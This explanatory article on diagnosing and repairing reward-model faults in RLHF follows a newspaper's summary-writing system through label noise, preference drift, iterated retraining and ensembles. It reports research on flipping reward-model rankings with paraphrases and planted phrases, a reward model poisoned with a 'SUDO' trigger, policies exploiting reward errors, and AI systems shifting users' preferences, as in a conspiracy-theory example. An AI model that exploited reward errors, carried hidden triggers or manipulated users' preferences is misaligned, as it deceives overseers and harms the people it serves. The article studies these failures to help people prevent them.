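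| Wrong | Right | 26% |
| Right | Right | 48% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% |

Some of the labels were probably wrong, so "resistance" doesn't always mean that the model failed to learn what people wanted. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Where it did find one, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both times, but on only 34% of those the reward model had ranked wrongly both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that noisy labels explain part of the 26%. However, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also be making the same errors about what is helpful, so someone would have to relabel a sample of these pairs to check whether the original labels were wrong.

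Regression can't separate the effect of a labelled feature from that of an unlabelled one. If the newspaper recorded headings but not length, the regression would attribute the full 0.8 to headings. A positive coefficient also doesn't prove a fault. Long summaries may deserve higher scores because they cover more decisions, in which case penalising length would make the reward model worse. To check, the newspaper can fit a second regression to readers' ratings of the same summaries. A feature that raises the reward model's scores a lot but readers' ratings only a little is more likely to be wrongly favoured than one that raises both.

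### Rankings that change with the wording

A reward model's ranking should survive any edit that leaves the better answer better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a failure of this kind preference instability. Let $y_w$ be the answer that people prefer and $y_l$ the other one, and let $\tilde y_w$ and $\tilde y_l$ be edited versions that people would still rank in the same order. The model is unstable on this pair if

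$$R(y_w) > R(y_l) \quad\text{but}\quad R(\tilde y_w) < R(\tilde y_l).$$

The researchers tried three kinds of edit on pairs of answers that the reward models had ranked correctly. First, they had GPT-4o paraphrase each answer around the five words or word pieces that most affected its score, repeating this until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times. Second, they added a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five such combinations. Third, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt of a reward model whose makers had trained it to reverse its rankings when the prompt contained that word.

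| Reward model | Safety pairs, paraphrased | Safety pairs, phrases added | Factual pairs, paraphrased | Factual pairs, phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 41% | 36% | 63% | 85% |
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | 38% | 33% | 64% | 72% |
| Beaver, 7 billion parameters | 53% | 76% | 60% | 99% |
| Deliberately poisoned model | 31% | 27% | 28% | 24% |

The table gives the share of correct rankings that flipped. "SUDO" flipped 93% of the poisoned model's safety rankings and 97% of its factual ones.

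These figures show how easily a determined search can flip a ranking, not how often ordinary rewording would. Some flips may also be reasonable, because a person who cannot check an answer might sensibly trust it less if it comes with a warning that it is misleading.

To look for the cause inside the reward model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a model's internal numbers into a much longer list of features, here 16,384, of which only a few are active at once. Training penalises both errors in reconstructing the original numbers and the total activity of the features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a warning phrase, whereas the original numbers mix many things together.

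A classifier then learned to tell the original pairs from the edited ones. On paraphrased safety pairs for the larger Skywork model, it was right 94.6% of the time using the sparse features and 50.9% using the original numbers, which is no better than guessing. But GPT-4o had written all the paraphrases, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy with the sparse features fell to 72.5%, so they still helped, but less than the main result suggests.

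The researchers tried two repairs that leave the reward model's parameters unchanged. Steering suppresses the 200 features that the edits had activated most. Residual correction learns a weight for every feature and adds the weighted total to the score. For the larger Skywork model on safety pairs, the results were:

| Edit | Repair | Flipped rankings restored | Correct rankings kept on unedited pairs |
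|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Steering | 29.5% | 85.8% |
| Paraphrase | Residual correction | 20.5% | 93.8% |
| Added phrases | Steering | 25.2% | 83.9% |
| Added phrases | Residual correction | 81.3% | 96.1% |

Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how common such edits are. Suppose the model originally ranked 1,000 safety pairs correctly and paraphrasing has since flipped 100 of them. Steering would fix about 30 of those but make the model misrank about 128 of the other 900. If added phrases had caused the flips instead, residual correction would fix about 81 and make the model misrank about 35 of the others. Steering for paraphrases also lowered the model's score on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to 81.4%, while residual correction barely changed it.

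The researchers ran a control experiment on the poisoned model to test whether they had found the right features. Against "SUDO", suppressing the selected features restored 95.1% of the rankings, while suppressing 200 random ones restored 14.1%. Against paraphrases, the figures were 35.4% and 34.8%. The method had evidently found the trigger word but not whatever made the model sensitive to paraphrasing. The researchers suggest this may be because paraphrasing makes small changes to many features, including some that carry legitimate meaning. Sparse autoencoders are therefore most promising for faults that depend on a distinctive word or phrase, but the newspaper could often find those more easily by comparing edited pairs.

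### Where the preference came from

After confirming a fault, the editor needs to find its source, because the source affects how to retrain the model. The labels are the obvious place to look. Bharadwaj's team examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind their four reward models. When only one of the two answers used jargon, labellers had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Even an imbalance this small can train a reward model to favour jargon.

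The preference for jargon may come from the language model used to build the reward model rather than from the labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten open reward models and found that the values they favoured depended partly on the language models they were built from. The newspaper can check by fitting a second reward model to the same comparisons, starting from a different language model. If the preference disappears, it probably came from the original language model, and collecting more labels of the same kind may do little to remove it. If it remains, the editor should look first at the pairs in which labellers chose the answer with more jargon.

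## Telling changes in people's judgements from errors in the model

When a reward model agrees with new labels less often than it used to, the editor still has to find out whether the model is scoring the policy's new summaries incorrectly or readers' preferences have changed.

### Three measurements

Suppose the newspaper refitted its reward model two years ago, and the new version matched 76% of the held-out labels. Its parameters have not changed since. The editor now takes three measurements:

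| Pairs of summaries | Labels | Agreement with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | 76% |
| Old | Fresh | 73% |
| Current | Fresh | 64% |

The top two rows differ only in their labels, so changed judgements account for 3 points of the fall. The bottom two differ only in their summaries, so changed outputs account for up to 9 points. The top row should repeat the original result exactly. If it doesn't, somebody has altered the model or the software around it.

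The same people should label the old and current pairs, mixed together, in the same weeks. Some of them should be the original labellers, because otherwise the 3 points might mean that the newspaper had hired people with different tastes, not that anyone had changed their mind.

The 3-point fall could also be chance. Two labellers disagree on about 27% of pairs even when they work at the same time, so on 1,000 old pairs about 270 fresh labels would differ from the originals even if people's judgements hadn't changed. A 3-point fall means that, of those 270 pairs, the model agreed with the original label on about 150 and the fresh label on about 120. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. With 3,000 old pairs, the same fall would be unlikely to happen by chance.

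The old pairs should also come from a set that nobody used to choose between models, because picking the model that scored best on that set would have inflated the original 76%.

The 9 points need a different check, because current pairs may be harder to judge. Suppose two labellers agree on 73% of the old pairs but only 62% of the current ones. Each labeller would then be right about 84% of the time on old pairs and 74% on current ones, by the earlier calculation for the ceiling on a model's score. The reward model is right on about 84% of the old pairs. If it were equally accurate on the current ones, it would match about 67% of their labels. Less reliable labels would then explain about 6 of the 9 points, and the model's lower accuracy about 3. If labellers instead agree as often on current pairs as on old ones, the reward model probably ranks current summaries less accurately than old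 ones.

### Familiar outputs and new ones

A fall caused by changed outputs doesn't have to involve anything new. Perhaps the reward model was always weak on summaries that contain exact sums of money, and the policy now writes more of them. Suppose such summaries made up 20% of the old pairs and make up 80% of the current ones:

| | Without exact sums | With exact sums | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
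| Old pairs, original labels | 79% | 64% | 76% |
| Old pairs, fresh labels | 76% | 61% | 73% |
| Current pairs, fresh labels | 76% | 61% | 64% |

Agreement on each kind of pair is the same in the bottom two rows, so the whole 9-point fall comes from the change in the mix of pairs.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a general method for separating such causes. In one example, they fitted a model that predicts whether people have jobs to census data from West Virginia. It was right 70% of the time there, but only 61% of the time in Maryland. Accuracy might have dropped because Maryland has more of the people whom the model already often misclassified, in which case giving those people more weight in the West Virginia data could help. Similar people might instead have different chances of having a job in the two states,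 which would call for new labels or new information about each person. Or Maryland might have kinds of people who were rare in West Virginia, in which case the developers would need examples of them.

The method compares old and new labels only on items that are common in both datasets. If a kind of item makes up a share $p$ of the old data and $q$ of the new, its weight in the comparison is proportional to

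$$\frac{pq}{p+q}.$$

In the newspaper's example this is 0.16 for both kinds of pair, so they count equally. On that balanced mixture, the model matches 71.5% of the original labels and 68.5% of fresh ones, so changed judgements again account for 3 points. When the kinds are less obvious, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old items from new ones and give the most weight to items it can't clearly assign to either group.

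Some changes in judgement can't be measured. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a standard formula that measures the change in judgements on the new items. For the newspaper, that would require knowing how readers two years ago would have judged today's summaries. A statistician can estimate this for kinds of summary that existed then. For newer kinds, nobody can tell whether readers' judgements have changed, so some of the 9 points may come from changes in readers' judgements after all.

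### When the judge is not frozen

A reward model on the newspaper's own computers stays the same, but an AI judge hosted by another company may change without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes having the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors. Because the items and their labels stay fixed, the gap between the judge's scores and the labels can change only if the judge changes.

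In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five ordinary items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each kind of text. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test on the latest scores, raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot runs in which nothing had changed.

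Anchors with fixed labels can't detect a change in people's judgements. Li acknowledges that anchors become harder to interpret if the human standard changes, and recommends refreshing them periodically. The newspaper can use one set of old summaries to check both the judge and people's judgements, by having the judge rescore the summaries often and people relabel them occasionally.

### How much judgements move

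In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each hypothetical patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order each time.

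People gave an answer different from their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient. Much of this variation could be ordinary inconsistency, so the researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models' predictions matched.

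The trend was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.12. A model fitted to sixty answers contains some error, so two models of the same person would disagree somewhat even if her judgements never changed. But that error alone doesn't explain why disagreement grew with time. The trend was clearer among the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median. A model fitted to one of their sessions made more errors the later the questions were asked, and the increase was statistically significant for three of the four starting sessions.

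Two weeks of hypothetical choices show that a model fitted to one session can begin to go out of date within days, at least for some people. We can't tell from these choices how far values change over years.

### Criteria that change during grading

Labelling can also change people's judgements. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched as nine people who build products with language models set up an automatic evaluation. Most of them evaluated a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The participants chose criteria, graded outputs as good or bad, and received automatic checks selected to match their grades.

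The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output containing a term that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most of the terms were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent labels can hide a change of mind.

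Participants had only 40 minutes with the tool, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep arriving. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) found criteria drift among experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching. They also found that criteria written after seeing an output tended to be about features of that output. A grader who has read only machine-written summaries may therefore stop noticing what all of them leave out.

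For the newspaper, some of the 3 points may therefore come from what labellers have recently read rather than from two years of changing opinion. It can test this by having labellers new to the project judge both sets of pairs, with half starting on the old pairs and half on the current ones. If those who start with the current pairs judge the old summaries differently from those who start with the old pairs, reading the current summaries has shifted their standard.

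### Error, learning or a new preference

Suppose a reader once chose a summary that listed only the council's decisions, and now chooses one that also names who voted for each. If she switches back next week, the change was probably ordinary inconsistency, and the newspaper should average her answers.

If she keeps to her new choice, she may have learned something, for example that a councillor had voted to give his own brother a contract. If she had always wanted the newspaper to expose such things, she chose her old label without knowing about the vote, and the new one is better evidence even of what she wanted two years ago. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes a related criticism of RLHF, which collects judgements before people have seen the consequences of an answer.

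Or she may want something different. She used to read the summaries to find out about roadworks and has since become interested in local politics. Both labels were right when she gave them, but only the new one describes what she wants now.

Her choices look the same whether she learned something or acquired a new interest. The kidney study had a similar problem. Many participants based their decisions on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from repeated choices alone and also need people's reasons.

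The newspaper can show readers who changed their answer both of their choices and ask why they changed. Their explanations are imperfect evidence, since people can invent a reason after choosing. But a reader who says "I didn't notice the vote was missing" gives the editor more information than a second click would.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

If preferences have changed and the newer ones should count, old comparisons will pull a refitted reward model towards views that people no longer hold. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, reduce this pull by giving each comparison a weight that shrinks with age. The loss becomes

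$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log P_i,$$

where $T$ is the current period, $t_i$ is the period in which somebody made comparison $i$, and $P_i$ is the probability that the model gives to that person's choice. The factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 periods, because $0.95^{13.5}$ is about 0.5. If a period is a month, a comparison loses half its weight in a little over a year and 92% of it in just over four years. With $\gamma = 1$, every comparison counts equally, as in ordinary fitting.

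The formula can fit a reward model, but the researchers mainly used it with DPO and called the result non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO).

They also prove a limit on the trained policy's regret, measured by current preferences. For policies that depend on $d$ known features in a simple way, the regret is at most of the order

$$d\,\sqrt{B_T}\;n^{-1/4},$$

ignoring logarithmic terms. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons and $B_T$ is a limit on the total change in preferences over the whole period. Methods that assume fixed preferences have limits that shrink as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the limit takes four times as much data if preferences are fixed and 16 times as much if they may change.

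The result also assumes that developers know $B_T$, which the newspaper doesn't. It is reassuring only if preferences change more slowly over time, because if preferences keep moving and comparisons keep arriving at steady rates, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the limit rises instead of falling.

Son and colleagues created the changes in preference artificially for their experiments. In one dataset of 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 periods, one reward model labelled the comparisons before a chosen date and another labelled the rest. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model and tested how well it predicted the newer labels. NS-DPO was up to about 20 points more accurate than ordinary DPO when the two reward models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.

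Another experiment simulated gradual change by blending survey answers from the United States into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the language model could learn the trend for itself, made little difference.

No real person changed their mind in these experiments. For a third dataset, the researchers also calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know. The newspaper could instead hold out its most recent comparisons, try several values of $\gamma$, including 1, and keep the value that best predicts those comparisons.

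Discounting wastes information when old labels are still valid. Suppose the newspaper has collected the same number of comparisons every month for 100 months, and readers haven't changed. With $\gamma = 0.95$, its estimates will be about as precise as if it had used only 39 months of data at full weight, and their margins of error will be about 1.6 times as wide. NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO in a test where preferences didn't change, so the loss may be small when data are plentiful. Dropping everything before a cut-off date was harder to tune in a simulation, because a short window slowed training and a long one included outdated preferences.

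Age is also a crude guide to which labels are out of date. Readers may have changed their minds about naming who voted but not about invented sums of money, and the formula discounts both kinds of label equally. The newspaper's fresh labels on old pairs can show which judgements have changed. *PEARL* (2026) covers a related case where only some users' preferences change, and aims to forget selectively. In one simulation, the preferences of 75% of users shifted over three rounds and then stopped changing. By the tenth round, the method's average reward was 3.6 points higher than that of a method that never explored.

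### When the AI changed the preference

The assumption behind age-weighted training, that the newest preferences are the right ones to learn, is hard to defend if the AI system helped to produce them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the standard model of step-by-step decisions to cover this case.

The standard model, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The extended model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. The same action can therefore earn a different reward depending on which cognitive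 state the person judges it from.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob starts in a natural state, in which he rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three steps come out as follows:

| Whose judgement counts | Show conspiracy theories three times | Do nothing three times |
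|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead. Recommendation systems that train on clicks over time have a similar objective. If the system is judged only by the preferences Bob ends up with, influencing him is worthwhile even when it plans just one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this second case, because labellers judge a response after it may already have persuaded them.

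Counting only the original Bob's judgements seems safer, and developers do roughly this when they fit a reward model once and then train a policy on it for a long time. But if Bob already believed conspiracy theories when they collected his labels, the system would keep him believing them, and would lead him back to them if he began to doubt. Refitting the reward model later might not help, since Bob would give the same labels again.

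The earlier preference can also rest on a mistake about what satisfying it would be like. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that kept acting on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable.

The numbers in the table don't show whether to go by the earlier or the later Bob. They would be the same for a pupil who dislikes practising mathematics and later values it because of the lessons. Most people would side with the later pupil but the earlier Bob because of how each of them changed, and the model contains no information about that.

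Under the paper's most cautious proposal, a system should act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. This protects Bob, but with the same numbers it also rules out the pupil's lessons. Carroll's team compare eight standards, and each one either allows some undesirable influence or forbids too much. Their examples are deliberately tiny and assume that the developer knows every version's preferences. Real developers have to estimate those preferences, which makes choosing a standard even harder.

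The policy's influence on readers can also make the newspaper's three measurements look better than they should. If readers have come to like whatever the policy writes, their new labels on old pairs might match the reward model 80% of the time instead of 73%.

To detect this, the newspaper could spend six months giving a random group of readers only summaries written by journalists, then ask that group and the other readers to label the same pairs. Detecting a difference between 73% agreement in one group and 68% in the other would take about 1,300 labels from each, and more if each reader supplied many of them. The comparison may understate the influence, because readers talk to each other and one group could pick up the other's tastes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies such effects across whole populations and finds patterns that models of a single user don't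 easily predict.

If both groups have changed in the same way, something other than the machine-written summaries probably caused it, and the editor has a stronger case for following the new preference. If only the readers of those summaries have changed, the summaries are the likely cause, and she still has to decide whether these readers learned to value clear writing or just grew used to what they were given.

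## Retraining and other corrections

Once the editor knows why the reward model and her readers disagree, she can choose a repair. If the policy has begun writing summaries unlike the ones labellers compared, the usual repair is to label pairs of its current summaries, refit the reward model and train the policy again. Researchers call this cycle iterated RLHF. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Claude and Llama among the systems built with it. Until the new policy is ready, the newspaper can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day.

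### Retraining in rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested different ways of running the cycle. Each round goes as follows:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model picks the better one.
2. The researchers combine these comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
3. They fit a new reward model to the combined data, always starting from the same language model.
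4. They use the new reward model alone or combine it with the earlier ones.
5. They choose a starting point for the policy and train it with PPO.

Steps 2, 4 and 5 each involve a choice:

| Choice | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons to keep | Only the newest, all of them, or a sample from every round with the total held constant |
| Which reward to maximise | The newest model's score, the average or lowest score across all rounds' models, or the score of one model made by averaging their parameters |
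| Where to restart the policy | The original policy, the last trained policy, or a point between the last round's start and end |

The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. The team ran four rounds and repeated most setups with eight random seeds. One run of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor, plus 18 hours for scoring with the gold model.

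In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward beyond that distance, whichever comparisons the team had kept. Keeping all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

Retraining seems to help both by making the data more relevant and by adding more of it. A reward model fitted only to the newest data learns from 1,000 comparisons in round four, the same number as in round one, so its improvement must come from training on more relevant outputs. Keeping all the data gives it 4,000 comparisons. The mixed sample, which covered every round without adding data, did only slightly better than the newest data alone, so the extra benefit of keeping everything probably comes more from the amount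 of data than from its variety. Keeping everything also takes more computation, because the four reward models are fitted to 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, or 10,000 in total instead of 4,000.

Combining reward models from different rounds helped little when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well by round four as keeping all the data. The older models had never learned from the current policy's outputs, which may be why combining the smaller ones helped little.

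For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Further rounds aren't guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues point out that the standard proof of convergence requires a small change in the reward model to cause only a small change in the policy's outputs, and PPO doesn't ensure this.

The gold model also made no labelling errors, and its standard never changed. If readers' preferences have changed, keeping every old comparison preserves their outdated choices, so the newspaper should relabel old pairs or give them less weight as they age.

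### Comparing whole distributions of scores

The average proxy and gold rewards can move closer together while the two still differ on the highest-scoring outputs, which matter most in training. Wolf's team therefore also compared the full distributions of scores using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

They first rescaled each model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a harmless change of scale would not count as a difference. The calculation then needs a measure of how close two scores $a$ and $b$ are. With a width of 1, the squared exponential kernel is

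$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2}\right),$$

which is 1 for equal scores and nearly 0 for distant ones. The squared discrepancy is the average closeness of two proxy scores, plus the average closeness of two gold scores, minus twice the average closeness of a proxy score and a gold score. If both sets of scores come from the same distribution, the terms cancel.

Suppose the newspaper's reward model, after rescaling, gives half of the summaries −1 and half +1. A trusted judge gives a quarter of them −1.73 and the rest 0.58. Both sets have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the judge has found a small group of very bad summaries where the reward model has found two equal groups. The squared MMD is

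$$0.57 + 0.65 - 2 \times 0.55 = 0.12.$$

In each round of the experiment, the MMD fell at first and then rose as the policy moved far from its starting point, with the steepest rise in round one. The rise showed that the two models still scored the policy's later outputs differently, even in rounds where their average scores had come closer together.

MMD can't detect a reordering, however, because it doesn't depend on which score belongs to which output. A low MMD also doesn't guarantee the best policy. Fitting only to the newest data kept the MMD consistently low in the final round, but keeping all the data produced a higher gold reward. The newspaper should use MMD alongside a measure that pairs the scores for each output, such as the correlation within each meeting.

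### Why a damaged policy stays damaged

Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice in Wolf's experiments. Policies that continued from the last trained version overoptimised again in round two, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. The reward models kept improving, but these policies could no longer benefit from the improvement.

The team's intermediate option averages parameters:

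$$\theta_{\text{next start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{last start}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{last trained}}.$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, each new round begins halfway between where the last one started and where it ended. Results improved steadily from round to round, particularly with the larger reward models, but after four rounds they were still worse than with full restarts, and the worst runs did not recover.

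A corrected reward model can't remove a habit directly, because it only scores what the policy writes. Suppose the newspaper's policy now puts an invented sum in 999 of every 1,000 summaries, and training draws 16 summaries of each meeting. The chance that at least one of the 16 has no invented sum is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%. For the other 98% of meetings, every summary has an invented sum, so training has no better example to reinforce, even with a perfect reward model. Wolf and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the policy's outputs lose variety after long training.

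Restarting also erases anything useful the policy had learned. A version saved before the fault appeared may be a better starting point than the original, if people have checked its outputs.

Restarting doesn't help if the starting model has also learned the habit. Developers often train new models to imitate older models' outputs, so a fault can persist after the reward that caused it is gone, as happened with OpenAI's creature words. The newspaper therefore has to search the examples its model imitates as well as its comparisons. It should remove summaries with invented sums from the examples, but keep the comparisons in which readers rejected such summaries, because those teach the reward model to score them lower.

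### When retraining reinforces the error

Retraining a reward model on new labels usually corrects it, but in some conditions repeated retraining can make it worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse how the policy's outputs shape the next reward model, an influence that ordinary training ignores. A policy can exploit an error in the reward model, fill the next dataset with similar outputs and leave the retrained model with errors that the policy can exploit again.

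In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Such a model can't be right everywhere. If it fits the policy's latest outputs better, it may get worse on others, and the policy can shift to those next. Making the reward model larger often helped considerably, even with no other change.

One remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adjusts each output's score according to how the reward model responds to retraining. In its simplest practical form, the correction is the output's score after the latest retraining minus its score before, multiplied by a chosen weight. If a summary's score fell from 3 to 2, the reward model had probably overrated it and may still do so, since one update removes only part of an error. The correction is then −1 times the weight, which makes the policy less likely to learn from that summary.

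The researchers tested a version for paired comparisons on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another AI model to supply the preferences. On 817 questions, an AI judge preferred the corrected policy's answer 242 times and the ordinary policy's 201 times, with 374 ties. The corrected policy therefore won 54.6% of the decided cases, a small advantage. A version that used the true preferences to calculate the correction won 63.2%, but a developer who had those preferences for every output would have little need for a reward model. For now, the newspaper would do better to try a larger reward model.

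### Combining several reward models

Developers can also make a reward model harder to exploit by fitting several and combining their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach to overoptimisation in language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They fitted five reward models to the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

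They compared three ways of combining the scores. One takes the average. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \text{average} - \lambda \times \text{variance}.$$

Suppose the newspaper's five reward models all give a plain summary a score of 2, and give a summary containing an invented sum scores of 5, 2, 2, 2 and 1.5. The second summary wins on the average, 2.5 to 2, because one model greatly overrates it. It loses under worst-case scoring because its lowest score is 1.5. It also loses under uncertainty-weighted scoring with $\lambda = 0.5$, because the variance of its scores is 1.6, which lowers its score to 1.7.

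As in the EPIC comparison, the newspaper should first subtract each model's average score for the meeting, so that the five scores are comparable.

Coste's team used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model with 7 billion, and in some runs reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human error. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, but averaging did when the labels contained errors. All three methods improved the final gold reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In PPO training, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably limited improvement.

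These results are less encouraging for errors from biased human labels, because every member of the ensemble may learn the same bias. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the seed, and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when selecting the best of 16 outputs, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs more than half the time.

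Reward model ensembles performed better when their members had different pretraining seeds. On Reddit summaries, the largest of these ensembles achieved a 90.0% win rate over the starting policy with best-of-n, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same data, so the true gains may be smaller.

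Some faults persisted with every ensemble. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human comparisons to roughly 50% after training. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers. The models in each ensemble all gave these outputs high scores, so neither averaging the scores nor penalising differences between them corrected the faults.

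A simple calculation shows the limit. Suppose each reward model's error has a shared part with variance 0.5 and a separate part with variance 0.5. Averaging five models leaves an error variance of

$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{5} = 0.6,$$

and averaging a thousand still leaves just over 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for trained policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that its members' average reward would produce, including any bias they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement among judges gives no information about the shared error, so a low variance isn't evidence that a score is right.

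An ensemble of five reward models takes five fitting runs, and five times as many scores whenever the developers use it. The extra scoring takes little computation when a newspaper is choosing among 16 summaries, but a lot during a long training run. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less computation, such as several small scoring layers on one language model or a single model with averaged parameters. However, members that share a language model are more likely to share its errors. Pretraining several language models would be far beyond the newspaper's budget. It could instead build its reward models on language models from different companies, which may give some of the same variety.

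### Reward models that follow the policy

Full retraining is slow, so some researchers adjust the reward model at every training step. Huang, Xia and colleagues do this without any new human labels in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026). Their method, R2M, gives the reward model both the text of a response and the policy's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the policy computes while processing the response.

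An added attention layer extracts useful information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the response. The original representation has all the weight at first, and the weight gradually shifts to the combined one. After each policy update, the program treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It uses these pairs to update the attention layer and the final scoring layer. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores, because late in training the policy's responses become similar and their scores bunch together. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, which keeps the extra computation small.

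The researchers tested the method on policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters, with an AI judge comparing the answers to those of a reference model. For the larger policy:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.6% |
| Fixed reward model | 30.2% |
| Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states | 31.8% |
| Full R2M | 38.2% |
| R2M with random noise in place of the hidden states | 26.4% |
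| R2M with hidden states but no updates | 27.4% |

The method appears to need both the hidden states and the updates. On a fixed set of comparisons, the reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 69.2% when the team connected the hidden states, and rose to 78.6% after training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) takes a related approach, updating the reward model and the policy together on the policy's latest responses.

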